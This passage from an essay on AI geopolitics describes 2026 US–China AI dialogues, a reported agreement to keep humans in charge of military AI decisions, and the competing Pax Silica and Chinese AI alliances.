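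Pacing would mostly give citizens more time, since governments would need workers and soldiers for longer. Pooling would remove a government's excuse that it must automate to keep up with its rivals. But a body with the world's only superintelligence would be close to Bostrom's singleton, so people's safety would depend on who controlled it and who could remove those controllers.

The governments that matter most have agreed to much less. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super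 intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned Americans to have no illusions about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed.

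Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The two governments seem to have held no separate formal session of the new dialogue by late November.

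Bessent announced the most specific result, telling the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The 2026 understanding covers much more, but it is harder to hold either government to it.

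In Wendt's terms, this belongs to the society of states, in which rivals accept some rules and go on competing. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Some of his opponents want to go much further than the dialogue. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

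The United States and China are also organising their partners. The American-led Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, has 26 signatories, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Pax Silica does not commit its signatories to defend one another, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups. By joining both, smaller states can still get something from each side, as medieval frontier towns did when two lords claimed them.
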